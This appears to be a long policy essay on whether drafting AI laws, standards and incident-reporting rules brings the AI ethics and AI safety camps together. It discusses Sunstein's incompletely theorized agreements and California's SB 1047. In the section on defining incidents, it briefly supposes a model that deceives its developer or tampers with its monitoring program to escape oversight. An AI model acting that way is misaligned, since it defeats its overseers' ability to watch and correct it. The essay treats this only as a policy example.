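# Whether day-to-day AI policy work dissolves the divide between AI ethics and AI safety

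## The two camps and what counts as dissolving the divide

People who want governments to restrain artificial intelligence tend to fall into two camps. The AI ethics camp concentrates on harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance, exploitation of workers and loss of rights. The AI safety camp concentrates on catastrophic misuse of advanced AI and the possibility that humans lose control of it. The two camps have argued for years, often bitterly, about which dangers deserve money, staff and lawmakers' attention. According to one view, the argument fades once people start drafting laws, writing standards or running public institutes, because both camps then need much the same tools. The modest and ambitious versions of this view need different evidence.

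### What each camp fears and what it counts as evidence

A typical ethics case starts with a person whom a system has treated badly. Piper (2022), in *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, gave the example of software that refuses a woman the credit limit it would grant an equally qualified man, because its training data was biased. The camp also worries about the wider economy. Sarah Myers West, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, a New York group that studies the social consequences of AI, complained in the institute's *Trump’s artificial intelligence action plan is already stirring debate* that the rollout of AI pushes down wages and harms the environment and community health.

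Safety researchers worry most about alignment, the task of getting a system to do what people actually want from it. They fear that today's methods of training and oversight will become less and less adequate for this as systems grow more powerful. Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, holds one of the camp's more extreme views. In NPR's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, he warns that time is running out to stop a superhuman AI from wiping out humanity. The camp also worries about misuse. For example, a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

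The two camps differ in the evidence they use as well as in what they fear. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares the two research literatures and finds that ethics work deals mainly with injustice and tangible harm, while safety work tries to anticipate what new capabilities will make possible. Ethics researchers consult the people a system affects and study working conditions. Safety researchers attack models to see how they fail, or try to work out what happens inside them. Each side can therefore find the other's evidence irrelevant. An ethics researcher may see a stated probability of catastrophe as unsupported, and a safety researcher can answer that nobody can document the victims of a disaster before it happens.

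The camps also publish in different places. Ethics has two academic conferences of its own, one on AI, ethics and society and one on fairness, accountability and transparency, both of which began in 2018. Safety has no dedicated peer-reviewed conference, and much of its newest work appears as preprints and blog posts, often from company laboratories and specialist research groups.

### The quarrel of 2022 to 2024

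By August 2022, Piper was describing the groups as settled opponents. A longer extract from her article, Genetic Literacy Project's *What future dangers might artificial intelligence introduce?* (2022), quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, conceding that some people in long-term AI policy "tend to ignore, minimize, or just not consider" immediate harms. That November, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just begun a year of safety work at OpenAI, told an audience in Austin that until recently he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were near synonyms, but had since learned that the two communities "despise each other" (Häggström, 2024, *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*).

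The two camps began to fight openly in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published a letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) reproduces the demand. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a paper critical of language models, and its authors were furious. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* summarises the joint reply, in which the four listed authors blamed present harms on the people and corporations that deploy automated systems. They wanted regulators to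 concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, a less famous passage of that reply said that the four authors agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media. They had proposed these themselves in their 2021 paper. They rejected the letter anyway because they thought its "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed those recommendations. So the camps already agreed on some tools at the height of their dispute, and that agreement did not ease it.

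Two months later, the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* objected that such talk feeds an international race to build AI and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate on regulation. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, replied that these critics wanted to push a serious question aside. A civil society letter hosted by Free Press shows the resentment on the ethics side. Its signatories had lived with discriminatory AI and state surveillance, yet felt marginal whenever officials asked about risks.

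The dispute then moved into lobbying. As safety groups expanded in Washington, the computer scientists Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Deborah Raji accused them of drawing attention away from algorithmic bias. *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, a Transformer article by a self-described member of the safety community, replied that both camps were overlooking the technology industry's campaign to escape regulation altogether. *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground* (Arnold and Toner, 2024) similarly complained that the camps were reducing the opposition to industry lobbyists by fighting each other.

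### How much of the divide is real

If the two camps don't really exist, policy work has no divide to dissolve. In *Bridging concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh called the split between near-term and long-term concerns "a mistake". *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) gives the fullest statement of the objection. It describes the camps as stereotypes that spread through the press and social media. It argues that people disagree on many questions, including whether machines will soon do most paid work, whether companies hold too much power and whether anyone should be free to download the most capable models. Plenty of people hold combinations of views that fit neither stereotype. Open-source developers, security professionals and enthusiasts for faster AI progress also have a stake in the outcome, and some people on both the political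 left and right worry about runaway AI.

Others have disputed the two-camp picture for different reasons. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) counted three groups where most commentators saw two. The linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", rejected talk of a "schism" in a 2023 essay that OODA Loop excerpted, arguing that the groups had never been united in the first place. Her point corrects the history but doesn't bring the groups any closer. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), an earlier review by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, does more to blur the line between them. It covers a large body of safety research on the practical failings of current systems and warns that equating safety with extinction risk shuts out people who do that research for other reasons.

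Much of this is right, and it rules out treating either camp as a bloc with a fixed membership. But Bristow and colleagues also describe substantial differences between the groups. Safety people generally think that continued progress will eventually produce autonomous systems nobody can control, while ethics people generally put the chance of that in the foreseeable future at close to zero. Safety work mostly aims to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics work gives priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens. The groups also grew out of different disciplines and have often talked past each other. The disagreement about uncontrollable systems leads to arguments about urgency, how heavy regulation should be and who gets the money, and a person who drops every stereotype in the essay can still be on one side of those arguments.

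The labels have also outlasted the years of open conflict. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) still describes debates over present harm and future risk as repeating without progress, and McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, offers a guide to a range of competing voices. "Camp" is best read as shorthand for a leaning that is strong in some people and absent in others. The distance between the two research fields has to be measured.

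### The work and the people who do it

Three kinds of policy work are at issue. Legislators, their staff and agency lawyers draft statutes and regulations, and advocacy groups and companies propose wording. Standards writers, usually committees of experts from industry, government, universities and civil society, turn a phrase such as "manage the risks" into steps a company can follow and an outsider can check. Public AI institutes employ researchers and officials to test models, advise ministers and publish guidance.

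Little day-to-day AI policy work happens in public. *The invisible side of AI governance* argues that the safety community puts too little effort into this kind of work. Its author, a co-founder of the French Center for AI Safety, moved from technical research to governance and at first found behind-the-scenes policy work "alien and slightly distasteful". The job now includes work on UN forums, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and a reporting framework run through the OECD, the rich countries' policy organisation.

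Some people move between the camps. Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, based their 2024 proposals partly on conversations with advocates across the spectrum of concern. Sam Bowman, an AI professor, signed the extinction statement but has also researched ways to expose and reduce algorithmic bias and reviews papers for the main AI ethics conference, according to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024). These careers show that one person can hold both concerns, but they are weak evidence that policy work leads people to do so, and Bowman moved between the camps through research.

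### The tools both camps ask for

A few policy instruments, meaning tools that a rule can use, come up repeatedly. An audit is an examination of an AI system or the company behind it by someone independent enough to report problems. An incident report notifies a public body that a system has caused harm or come close to it. A disclosure duty requires a company to reveal information such as its training data, internal test results or how it manages risk. Whistleblower protection bars employers from punishing staff who report dangers or lawbreaking. Liability makes a company pay for damage that its system causes. Red teaming, which a rule can also require, is having testers try to make a system misbehave.

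Arnold and Toner recommended most of these and made some of them concrete. Federal agencies could require at least some of the AI systems they buy to be certified by an outside auditor, and a public board could oversee the auditors, as one already does for the accountants of listed companies. The government could take over collecting incident reports, which volunteers then mostly did, and add powers to investigate. Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, gave red teaming as an example of one procedure that can serve two purposes, since testers can use the same exercise to check a model for toxic output and to find out how much dangerous information it holds.

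Both camps can sincerely support "audits" but disagree once someone has to specify what the auditor will look for. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics researchers treat governance chiefly as a way to assign liability and hold someone to account, while safety researchers want it to keep systems technically reliable. An audit of hiring software for bias against women needs applicants' records and a legal standard of fairness, while an audit that checks whether a model will help with pathogens needs biologists and, probably, secrecy.

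### Two claims and three tests

The weak form of the claim that policy work dissolves the divide is only that people who draft rules can find policy tools both camps will support, while each camp keeps its own ranking of harms. Arnold and Toner claimed only this much when they offered policies that would satisfy the two sides "each for their own reasons". Legal scholars call such an arrangement an incompletely theorized agreement. *More evidence X-risk amplifies action against current AI*, an online forum post, says more bluntly that the camps speak different languages but that for policy recommendations the differences "don't seem to matter".

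The strong form holds that people who have negotiated a bill or a standard together come to care about the harms that concern the other camp, and move staff and money accordingly. Tokson and colleagues came close to this when they predicted that a political culture which recognises one kind of AI risk will be more open to recognising another. That is plausible, but they gave no example of it happening. Another forum post, *The current AI strategic landscape*, asserts that safety advocates increasingly worry about social problems they once played down. Even if they do, the change could come from the news, from funders or from the technology itself. Supporting the strong form would require evidence that priorities changed and some sign that policy work caused the change.

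Three tests help distinguish the claims. Agreement on instruments means that both camps support the same tool, whatever their reasons, and the evidence is in bill texts and official submissions. A joint coalition means that organisations from both camps sign, lobby or campaign together. Shared priorities means that both camps rank harms alike and spend effort on the same ones, which shows up in budgets, hiring and the mandates of public bodies. The weak claim requires only agreement on instruments. A joint coalition goes further, but its members may be united only by a common opponent. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use "compartmentalized coexistence" for groups that share standards meetings or forums while one side handles fairness and the other alignment. They note that this arrangement can support broad coalitions without settling deep disagreements.

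A hypothetical case shows how policy work can meet some of the tests for dissolving the divide and fail others. A state legislature considers a bill that would make AI companies report serious incidents to a new state office. A tenants' union supports it because landlords' screening software keeps rejecting families with clean records. A biosecurity group supports it because it wants the state to know when a chatbot nearly helps someone make a pathogen. The two groups agree on the instrument, but they testify on different days and never speak, so they have no coalition. Then a trade association attacks the bill, and they sign a joint letter and share a lobbyist. The bill passes with money for ten investigators, but the groups disagree about how to assign them, as the union wants eight on housing and the biosecurity group wants eight on the most powerful models.

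The reverse can also happen. Suppose a wave of fraud with cloned voices hits the state, and both organisations make it their top priority and assign staff to it. The union wants the software's makers to pay the victims, while the biosecurity group wants limits on who can use the software. After the row over the investigators, neither will sign the other's letter.

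## Why people with different fears can support the same rule

Legal theorists have long discussed how people can back the same law for different reasons. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), the American law professor Cass Sunstein argued that law can function among people who disagree about basic values because they often agree on a result, and on a modest explanation for it, without settling the deeper reasons. He called this an incompletely theorized agreement. Supporters of a law protecting endangered species, for example, don't have to agree on why it is right. Some think humans owe something to nature itself, while others want stable ecosystems or hope that an obscure plant will yield a medicine.

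One of Sunstein's examples is the US Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing federal crimes. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members disagreed on the ranking. Others wanted sentences that would deter crime at a reasonable cost, but nobody had the data to show how small differences in punishment affected offending. The commission was able to finish the guidelines because it gave up on finding a theory of punishment and started from the average of past sentences. Sunstein warned that a group can agree on a bad rule, and that the commission may have built ignorance or prejudice into its guidelines.

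The losing side gives up less in agreements like this. A judge who loses an argument about one case, without a general theory at stake, can keep her convictions and try again in the next. The same is true of the two AI camps. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors rejected the 2023 pause letter over its alarmist tone. But a statute can require watermarks on synthetic media without describing any danger, so a critic of extinction talk can support it without conceding anything.

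It matters, however, whether people agree on a decision or on a principle. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) described judges who get stuck on an abstract question and turn to a more particular one, such as who should win the case. In his lectures he also described the opposite pattern, in which everyone accepts a broad principle but disagrees about what it requires. American legislators have created large agencies by agreeing that regulation should be "feasible" or "reasonable", and have left officials who had no part in the agreement to decide what those words mean. If both AI camps agree that companies should report "serious" incidents, they are in much the same position as those legislators, with most of the decisions still to be made.

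Unlike judges, who must decide the case in front of them, legislators who cannot agree can let a bill die.

### Applying the idea to AI

The policy researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy in 2021. They wrote about people focused on near-term and long-term problems, who roughly match the ethics and safety camps. They argued that an incompletely theorized agreement makes sense when a disagreement looks unlikely to end soon and a shared practical problem cannot wait, and they thought AI policy met both conditions. They expected institutions and public attitudes to become harder to change within a few years, and they thought lawmakers who watched the experts argue might start to treat them as rival interest groups. They acknowledged that others could dispute both the urgency and how long the disagreement would last.

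People with different fears about AI may support the same rules against disinformation. Those worried about present harms want to stop the manipulation of voters, while those worried about the distant future want a society that can still reason well when it faces more powerful systems. The two groups may also agree about technology that lets authorities shape what people see and believe. Critics of surveillance already oppose it, and some long-term thinkers fear that one generation or party could use it to lock in its values indefinitely.

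They also looked for precedents. Governments with very different philosophies accepted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In 1975 biologists worried about recombinant DNA, a method of splicing genes from different organisms, met at Asilomar in California and set common standards. In the 1950s and 1960s American scientists who opposed anti-missile defences changed how officials thought about nuclear deterrence, which helped lead to a treaty with the Soviet Union in 1972. They treated nanotechnology as a warning, because a public feud between two of its leading figures in 2003 left people with a crude picture of the field and may have reduced its influence.

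These episodes are better evidence that a united group of experts gets heard than that a divided group can unite. The missile scientists largely agreed on the policy they wanted. The human rights declaration's supporters disagreed about first principles, so it is a closer match, but it consists of broad statements that governments have interpreted differently ever since.

Stix and Maas saw such agreements as a stopgap that could not replace deeper debate, and they conceded several weaknesses. People who skip over their disagreement may not know how far their agreement extends, so it can collapse without warning when a new question comes up. Two groups that settle quickly on one policy may also cut short a conversation that would have led both to prefer another. Stix and Maas also worried that an agreement could be too vague. If the camps agree only that developers should act responsibly,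 they hide their dispute and lose the chance to argue it openly, without gaining a policy that companies can apply, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

### Two sets of reasons for six tools

In 2024, Arnold and Toner made more concrete proposals, listing six tools that both camps could support. They spelled out each camp's reasons mainly for transparency, which they thought would expose present harms and hint at how future systems might fail. For the other tools, each camp's reasons follow fairly directly from what it fears.

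| Tool | Why the ethics camp would want it | Why the safety camp would want it |
|---|---|---|
| Public-sector expertise | Agencies need staff who can recognise a discriminatory system when its maker denies the problem | Governments need staff who can judge a developer's claims about a dangerous model |
| Measurement science | Comparable error rates show which groups bear a system's mistakes | Repeatable tests show when a model is gaining dangerous abilities |
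| Third-party audits | The people a system affects usually cannot inspect it themselves | A developer racing its rivals has a motive to play down a bad test result |
| Incident tracking | Many small injuries, put together, can reveal a pattern that no single victim could prove | Near misses give warning before a disaster |
| Disclosure | Details of training data and testing help outsiders find present harms | The same details may reveal how stronger systems could fail |
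| Liability | Injured people can get compensation | Companies have a financial reason to prevent harm in advance |

The six differ in how much they leave unsettled, and expertise leaves the least. Arnold and Toner wanted higher public salaries, faster hiring and proper budgets, all of which would help a regulator whatever it regulates, though someone must eventually choose between hiring a discrimination lawyer and a virologist. Measurement comes next. They complained that developers' tests are ad hoc and hard to reproduce, so a marketing team can pick the figures that make the product look good. Better methods would help everyone, but researchers still have to choose what to measure first.

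Agreement on liability leaves much more undecided. Arnold and Toner reported that both camps seemed to agree "in broad strokes" that developers of unreasonably risky or harmful AI should pay for the damage. But "unreasonably" is open to interpretation, as "feasible" was in the agency laws, and the two camps would be working on different parts of liability. A job applicant who suspects discrimination needs rules that help her prove what happened inside software she cannot see. A safety advocate would probably care more about compulsory insurance, because a catastrophe could cost more than any developer owns.

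There is some evidence that such agreement occurs outside policy papers. Transformer pointed out in 2024 that both communities had supported the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. But both documents are long, and a group can support a long document for the sake of one part.

### Drafting a duty to report incidents

Suppose both camps testify for a bill that would require companies to report AI incidents. A drafter then has to define "incident", set a threshold for reporting, decide who receives the reports and provide funding for enforcement.

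*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) shows that definitions of an AI incident already differ. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, accepts alleged harms and near misses. The OECD's definition requires actual harm but includes violations of human and labour rights. The EU's AI Act also leaves out near misses and covers breaches of fundamental-rights law. California's law on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, does not list discrimination. It does cover a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this clearly raises the risk of catastrophe, even when nobody gets hurt.

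The European definition of a serious incident covers hiring software that unlawfully rejects hundreds of qualified women. It does not cover a model that tampers with the program monitoring it if engineers at the laboratory discover the tampering and shut the model down before it does any damage. The Californian definition could cover the tampering, but not the hiring case. A drafter can satisfy both camps by listing both events, and neither camp has much reason to object to the other's clause. But the camps then no longer want the same thing, and each supports the other's clause in exchange for its own.

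The threshold is harder to set because the two events have no common scale. Counts of deaths and dollars suit a sudden disaster, and US frontier laws use them, but discrimination usually consists of many small injuries. Sidhu and colleagues list counting the harm that one model spreads over many people as an open problem. EU rules for financial firms may offer a partial solution. They let related computer failures with the same root cause count together towards a threshold, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026). Under a similar rule, hundreds of rejections could count as one serious incident.

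Someone would still have to notice the rejections. A laboratory can find tampering in its own logs, but the maker of hiring software may never learn whom its customers turned away. Sidhu and colleagues observe that companies may be unable to detect diffuse harms unless the people affected complain. The ethics camp therefore needs duties on employers as well as developers, and an easy way for ordinary people to file a report. The safety camp needs neither for its own purposes and would rather have a low threshold for reporting near misses inside laboratories.

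The next question is who should receive the reports. A civil rights agency understands hiring, while a security office is better placed to handle a model that evades its monitors. The EU has in effect chosen two recipients. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), reports on high-risk systems such as hiring software go to national authorities, while reports on the most powerful general-purpose models go to the EU's AI Office. Nobody has a mandate to combine the reports or publish them, and California does not require publication either. Secrecy defeats much of what the ethics camp wants, because victims and journalists never find out. But a safety advocate may welcome secrecy when a report explains how someone got a model to help with a weapon.

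Even reporting deadlines can imply a ranking of harms. Under the AI Act, a company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death, and fifteen to report most other incidents, including breaches of fundamental rights such as discrimination. The differences may simply reflect how quickly officials need to respond, but a drafter who copies these deadlines gives discrimination the lowest priority.

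The bill now has two kinds of incident, two thresholds and two recipients for reports, but the drafter has only one budget. Adding a clause to please an ally was easy, whereas investigators are scarce, as the tenants' union and the biosecurity group found. Their agreement on a common tool ended when they had to define an incident, and the bargain that replaced it ends when the legislature has to decide which reports someone will actually read. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) recommends public money for volunteer databases as a check on companies' own reports. This would be a cheap supplement, but the legislature would still have to choose. Mengesha and colleagues point out that databases built from news stories favour dramatic events reported in English over chronic and diffuse harm.

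Most governments have not reached this stage. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers four areas of governance and finds that governments most often lack a rule on incident reporting. It records 27 provisions that require or recommend reporting and 78 confirmed absences. Only two of the United Kingdom's 44 provisions across the four areas concern serious incidents. Disagreement between the camps may not be the cause. Arnold and Toner expected serious opposition to any government tracking system, based on the fights over similar rules in cybersecurity.

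### What the advocacy coalition framework predicts

Political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith offered a less hopeful account of how opponents bargain. They created the advocacy coalition framework in the 1980s to explain how policy changes over a decade or more. *The advocacy coalition framework* (Weible and Nohrstedt, 2012) describes the three levels of belief it uses. Deep core beliefs are general values. Policy core beliefs concern one field, and in AI they would include the belief that discrimination deserves more attention than speculative disasters, or the reverse. Secondary beliefs concern narrower matters, such as the length of a deadline. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith proposed that people give up secondary beliefs before they admit any weakness in their policy core, and that allies and opponents in a major controversy stay fairly stable for about ten years.

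This helps to explain why the seemingly technical definition of an incident causes so much trouble, because it determines which harms count. The camps can easily compromise between a ten-day and a fifteen-day deadline, but there is no midpoint on whether an event without a victim is worth investigating.

The framework does allow for opponents to learn from each other. Its originators thought this most likely when conflict is moderate, good quantitative data is available, and the two sides meet in a prestigious forum governed by professional norms. The evidence is mixed, although one study of Danish pharmacy policy found that such learning had changed policy core beliefs as well as details. Negotiation tends to begin when both sides find the current situation intolerable and have nowhere else to take their case. AI advocates usually do have somewhere else to go, since a group that loses in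 Congress can try a state legislature, a court or the EU.

AI policy may also be too young for the framework to apply fully. Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems*, surveyed organisations involved in three new policy issues in Switzerland (fracking, food waste and resistance to antibiotics). They grouped the organisations by core beliefs and then by preferred policy instruments, and the two groupings overlapped poorly. In the fracking case, six green and left-wing organisations differed from the rest in their core beliefs, while four opponents of a ban differed from the rest in the instruments they preferred. No organisation was in both sets.

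They also asked each organisation whom it worked with closely. On food waste, the smaller of the two groups defined by core beliefs had 25 per cent of the possible working ties with the larger group, but only 17 per cent of those among its own members. So organisations with different values do work together while an issue is new. But Switzerland has a tradition of consensus, the samples were small, and a single survey cannot show whether such ties last. AI policy is also leaving this early stage, now that the EU and several American states have laws in force.

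The ethics and safety camps may also belong to the same coalition. Müller-Perron (2025), in *The dynamics of AI policymaking in the US*, applied the framework to the Biden years and found one coalition that favoured minimal regulation and another that favoured stricter controls. These coalitions are divided by how much regulation they want, not by which harm they fear. If support for strict regulation is the belief that matters most, the framework would predict a durable alliance between the two camps, with quarrels over details. If the ranking of harms matters more, it would predict two coalitions that cooperate occasionally.

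Under both theories, the two camps can support the same instruments without changing their priorities, so a bill backed by both cannot show which theory is right. The theories differ on what happens as the text becomes more specific. Sunstein's account is that detail should help people who disagree in the abstract to agree. Under the framework, detail helps them agree on forms and deadlines but makes agreement harder once it affects how harms are ranked. The reporting example fits the framework better, but it is hypothetical and can only illustrate the point.

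The theories also differ about how change happens over time. Sunstein thought that incomplete agreements leave room for moral views to evolve, so people who start with a practical bargain might end up closer together. In the framework, major change requires a shock, learning or a negotiated settlement, none of which is sufficient by itself. A recent study of German munitions policy, summarised by Policy & Politics in *Advocacy Coalition Framework, self-interest and policy change in German munitions policy* (2026), gives more support to the strong claim. It found that cooperation can also develop when old coalitions dissolve, new participants arrive and beliefs align across groups.

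### Whether shared tools shrink the demands

Some people on the ethics side would regard even a successful agreement as a loss. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (2023), Brian J. Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, responded to a speech in which Vice President Kamala Harris defined AI safety to include both threats to humanity and harm to vulnerable communities. Chen accepted that this broad definition was clever politics, but he feared that activists who joined in would end up "enforcing a routine of technical auditing, evaluation, and risk mitigation" and lose the chance to challenge the surveillance and the decline in workers' power that make AI profitable.

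He drew a parallel with American policing from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. In the 1940s the Truman administration promised Black Americans safety from "lawless violence" by white mobs. Murakawa argues that this promise made lawful violence by the state look legitimate, and reformers turned to modernising police forces. Police procedures improved while the prison population grew. The parallel is suggestive, but it cannot show that AI audits will have a similar effect.

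The reporting duty gives Chen a stronger argument than the history does. A warehouse could use software that tracks every worker and sets a pace that leaves them exhausted. If this is legal and the software works as intended, then under most definitions the company has no incident to report. A union that had spent two years winning an incident law would have gained nothing for these workers. Safety campaigners who want to halt the development of superhuman AI have a similar problem, because a law on how companies report accidents is written on the assumption that they will keep building.

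Supporters of shared tools can reply that weak tools can be strengthened later. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) points to privacy and civil rights law, where financial and legal liability turned practices that companies had considered "nice to have" into "must haves". *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* already proposes extending the EU's reporting duty to every type of incident, with a common system for classifying them. Once an office exists and companies are used to reporting, amending the law is easier than passing a new one. Reports may also supply the evidence for stricter measures. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that governments should consider new regulation when both the number of people exposed and the rate of harm are rising.

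This reply works better for some harms than for others. A stronger reporting law would catch more cases of discrimination and dangerous failure, because somebody can record those events. It would do little about the warehouse unless lawmakers first decided that the pace itself was a wrong. Stix and Maas argued for acting quickly because early choices about AI policy would become hard to change. If they were right, that is also a reason not to rely on later improvements, since a law that begins by counting only accidents may continue to do so.

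## Drafting laws for the most advanced models

California's legislature has twice passed a bill to regulate the most advanced AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed a much lighter one, SB 53, in 2025. New York and Illinois have since adopted laws with much of the same wording. The same basic text went through many drafts, and comparing them shows what supporters and opponents changed. Unions, actors and women's groups joined a campaign that AI safety advocates had helped to start, but the laws still define harm almost entirely in the safety camp's terms.

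### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, aimed SB 1047 at a handful of very large models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered some retrained versions of those models if the retraining cost more than $10 million.

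Most of the bill's duties depended on its definition of "critical harm". The definition covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The same threshold applied if a model acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. A final clause added other comparably severe harms to public safety and security. The bill put no number on "mass casualties".

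Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, build the ability to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm, and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. From 2026 an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. The developer would also have had to publish redacted copies of the protocol and the audit, and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

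If a violation killed or injured someone, damaged property or put the public in imminent danger, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 per cent for a repeat violation. For a model that just met the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would have been about $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also have sued for damages. A company that had done all the required paperwork could still have lost such a case by failing to take "reasonable care", which was the part of the bill developers had most reason to fear.

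The bill would also have set up a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve changes in which models the law covered. The bill reserved seats for experts in weapons, AI safety and infrastructure cybersecurity, for the AI industry and open-source developers, and for two academics who study AI. The Senate Rules Committee could have filled the remaining two seats as it liked. The bill did not reserve a seat for a civil rights lawyer or a trade unionist.

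### How the coalition grew

In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside organisations that promote it and often help write it. SB 1047 had three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the group behind the 2023 extinction statement; Encode Justice, a youth organisation; and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group that wanted the benefits of AI to be shared more widely.

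Economic Security's demands concerned fair access to computing power and large models, and had little to do with catastrophe. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), it argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to both and could favour some customers over others. The April version of the bill therefore required published prices and banned unfair price discrimination. It also provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups that could not afford to rent enough computing power from these companies. The legislature passed the bill in August with CalCompute but without the pricing rules.

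CalCompute was Economic Security's idea, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill and relied on anonymous sources in the campaign. The author supposed that "someone made some kind of deal" to combine the group's wish list with the safety advocates'. This account is second-hand, but it fits the bill's text, in which the cluster and the safety duties are almost unrelated. The hypothetical incident bill ended in the same kind of bargain, with each camp accepting the other's clause to get its own.

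The Judiciary Committee's list of supporters in April had 41 names, most of them AI safety groups and technology firms. The only union was a district council of iron workers. After the veto, the sponsors' joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), named a wider range of supporters: the service employees' union SEIU, the food workers' union UFCW, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the state labour federation, the National Organization for Women, ParentsTogether, the Latino Community Foundation and more than 180 artists. Accountable Tech, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, had organised a petition with over 7,000 signatures.

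Some of these supporters had concerns other than catastrophe. Astral Codex Ten read SAG-AFTRA's letter to the governor as mainly a protest against software that copies actors' voices and takes their jobs, although a later open letter showed more interest in existential risk. The policy writer Dean Ball, who opposed the bill, claimed that some of the actors Encode recruited supported it even though they dismissed the possibility of catastrophe altogether. Ball meant this as a criticism, but people who back the same law while disagreeing about the danger are doing what Sunstein described.

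The definition of harm barely changed while the coalition was growing. The April text already listed mass casualties from weapons, $500 million of damage from cyberattacks, and $500 million of damage from a model acting like a criminal. The August text kept all of these and allowed mass casualties as an alternative to the dollar figure. Developers' duties did change, mostly in their favour. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) lists complaints that Wiener had removed criminal penalties for perjury, narrowed the state's power to act before any harm occurred, and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". Some of the amendments came from Anthropic, which then gave the bill measured support. No union or women's group got a wider definition of harm, and it isn't clear whether any asked for one.

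### Objections from people worried about present harms

Zoe Lofgren, a California politician and the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, didn't belong to any camp but made the ethics camp's usual argument against the bill. Kohler quotes her complaint that it dealt with "hypothetical rather than demonstrable risks". She listed discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, misinformation, environmental damage and lost jobs among the demonstrable ones. Wiener replied, "You can't do everything in one bill" (Goldman, 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*), and said that other bills before the legislature dealt with many of these risks.

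Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, which hosts openly shared models, had a different objection. He told Goldman that he agreed with the aim of making developers more accountable, but thought the drafters misunderstood who trains large models. Public bodies, charities and coalitions of researchers train them as well as big companies, and outsiders learn much of what they know about the technology from these groups' models. He worried that a safety law could make independent scrutiny harder.

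The positions of the ethics camp's best-known institutions are harder to determine. The AI Now Institute, Data & Society and DAIR, the research institute that Timnit Gebru founded, are not among the supporters or opponents in the committee's April 2024 list or the Assembly's September 2025 list for SB 53. Organisations stay off such lists for many reasons, including a shortage of staff and a focus on other states, so their absence is not evidence that they approved or disapproved.

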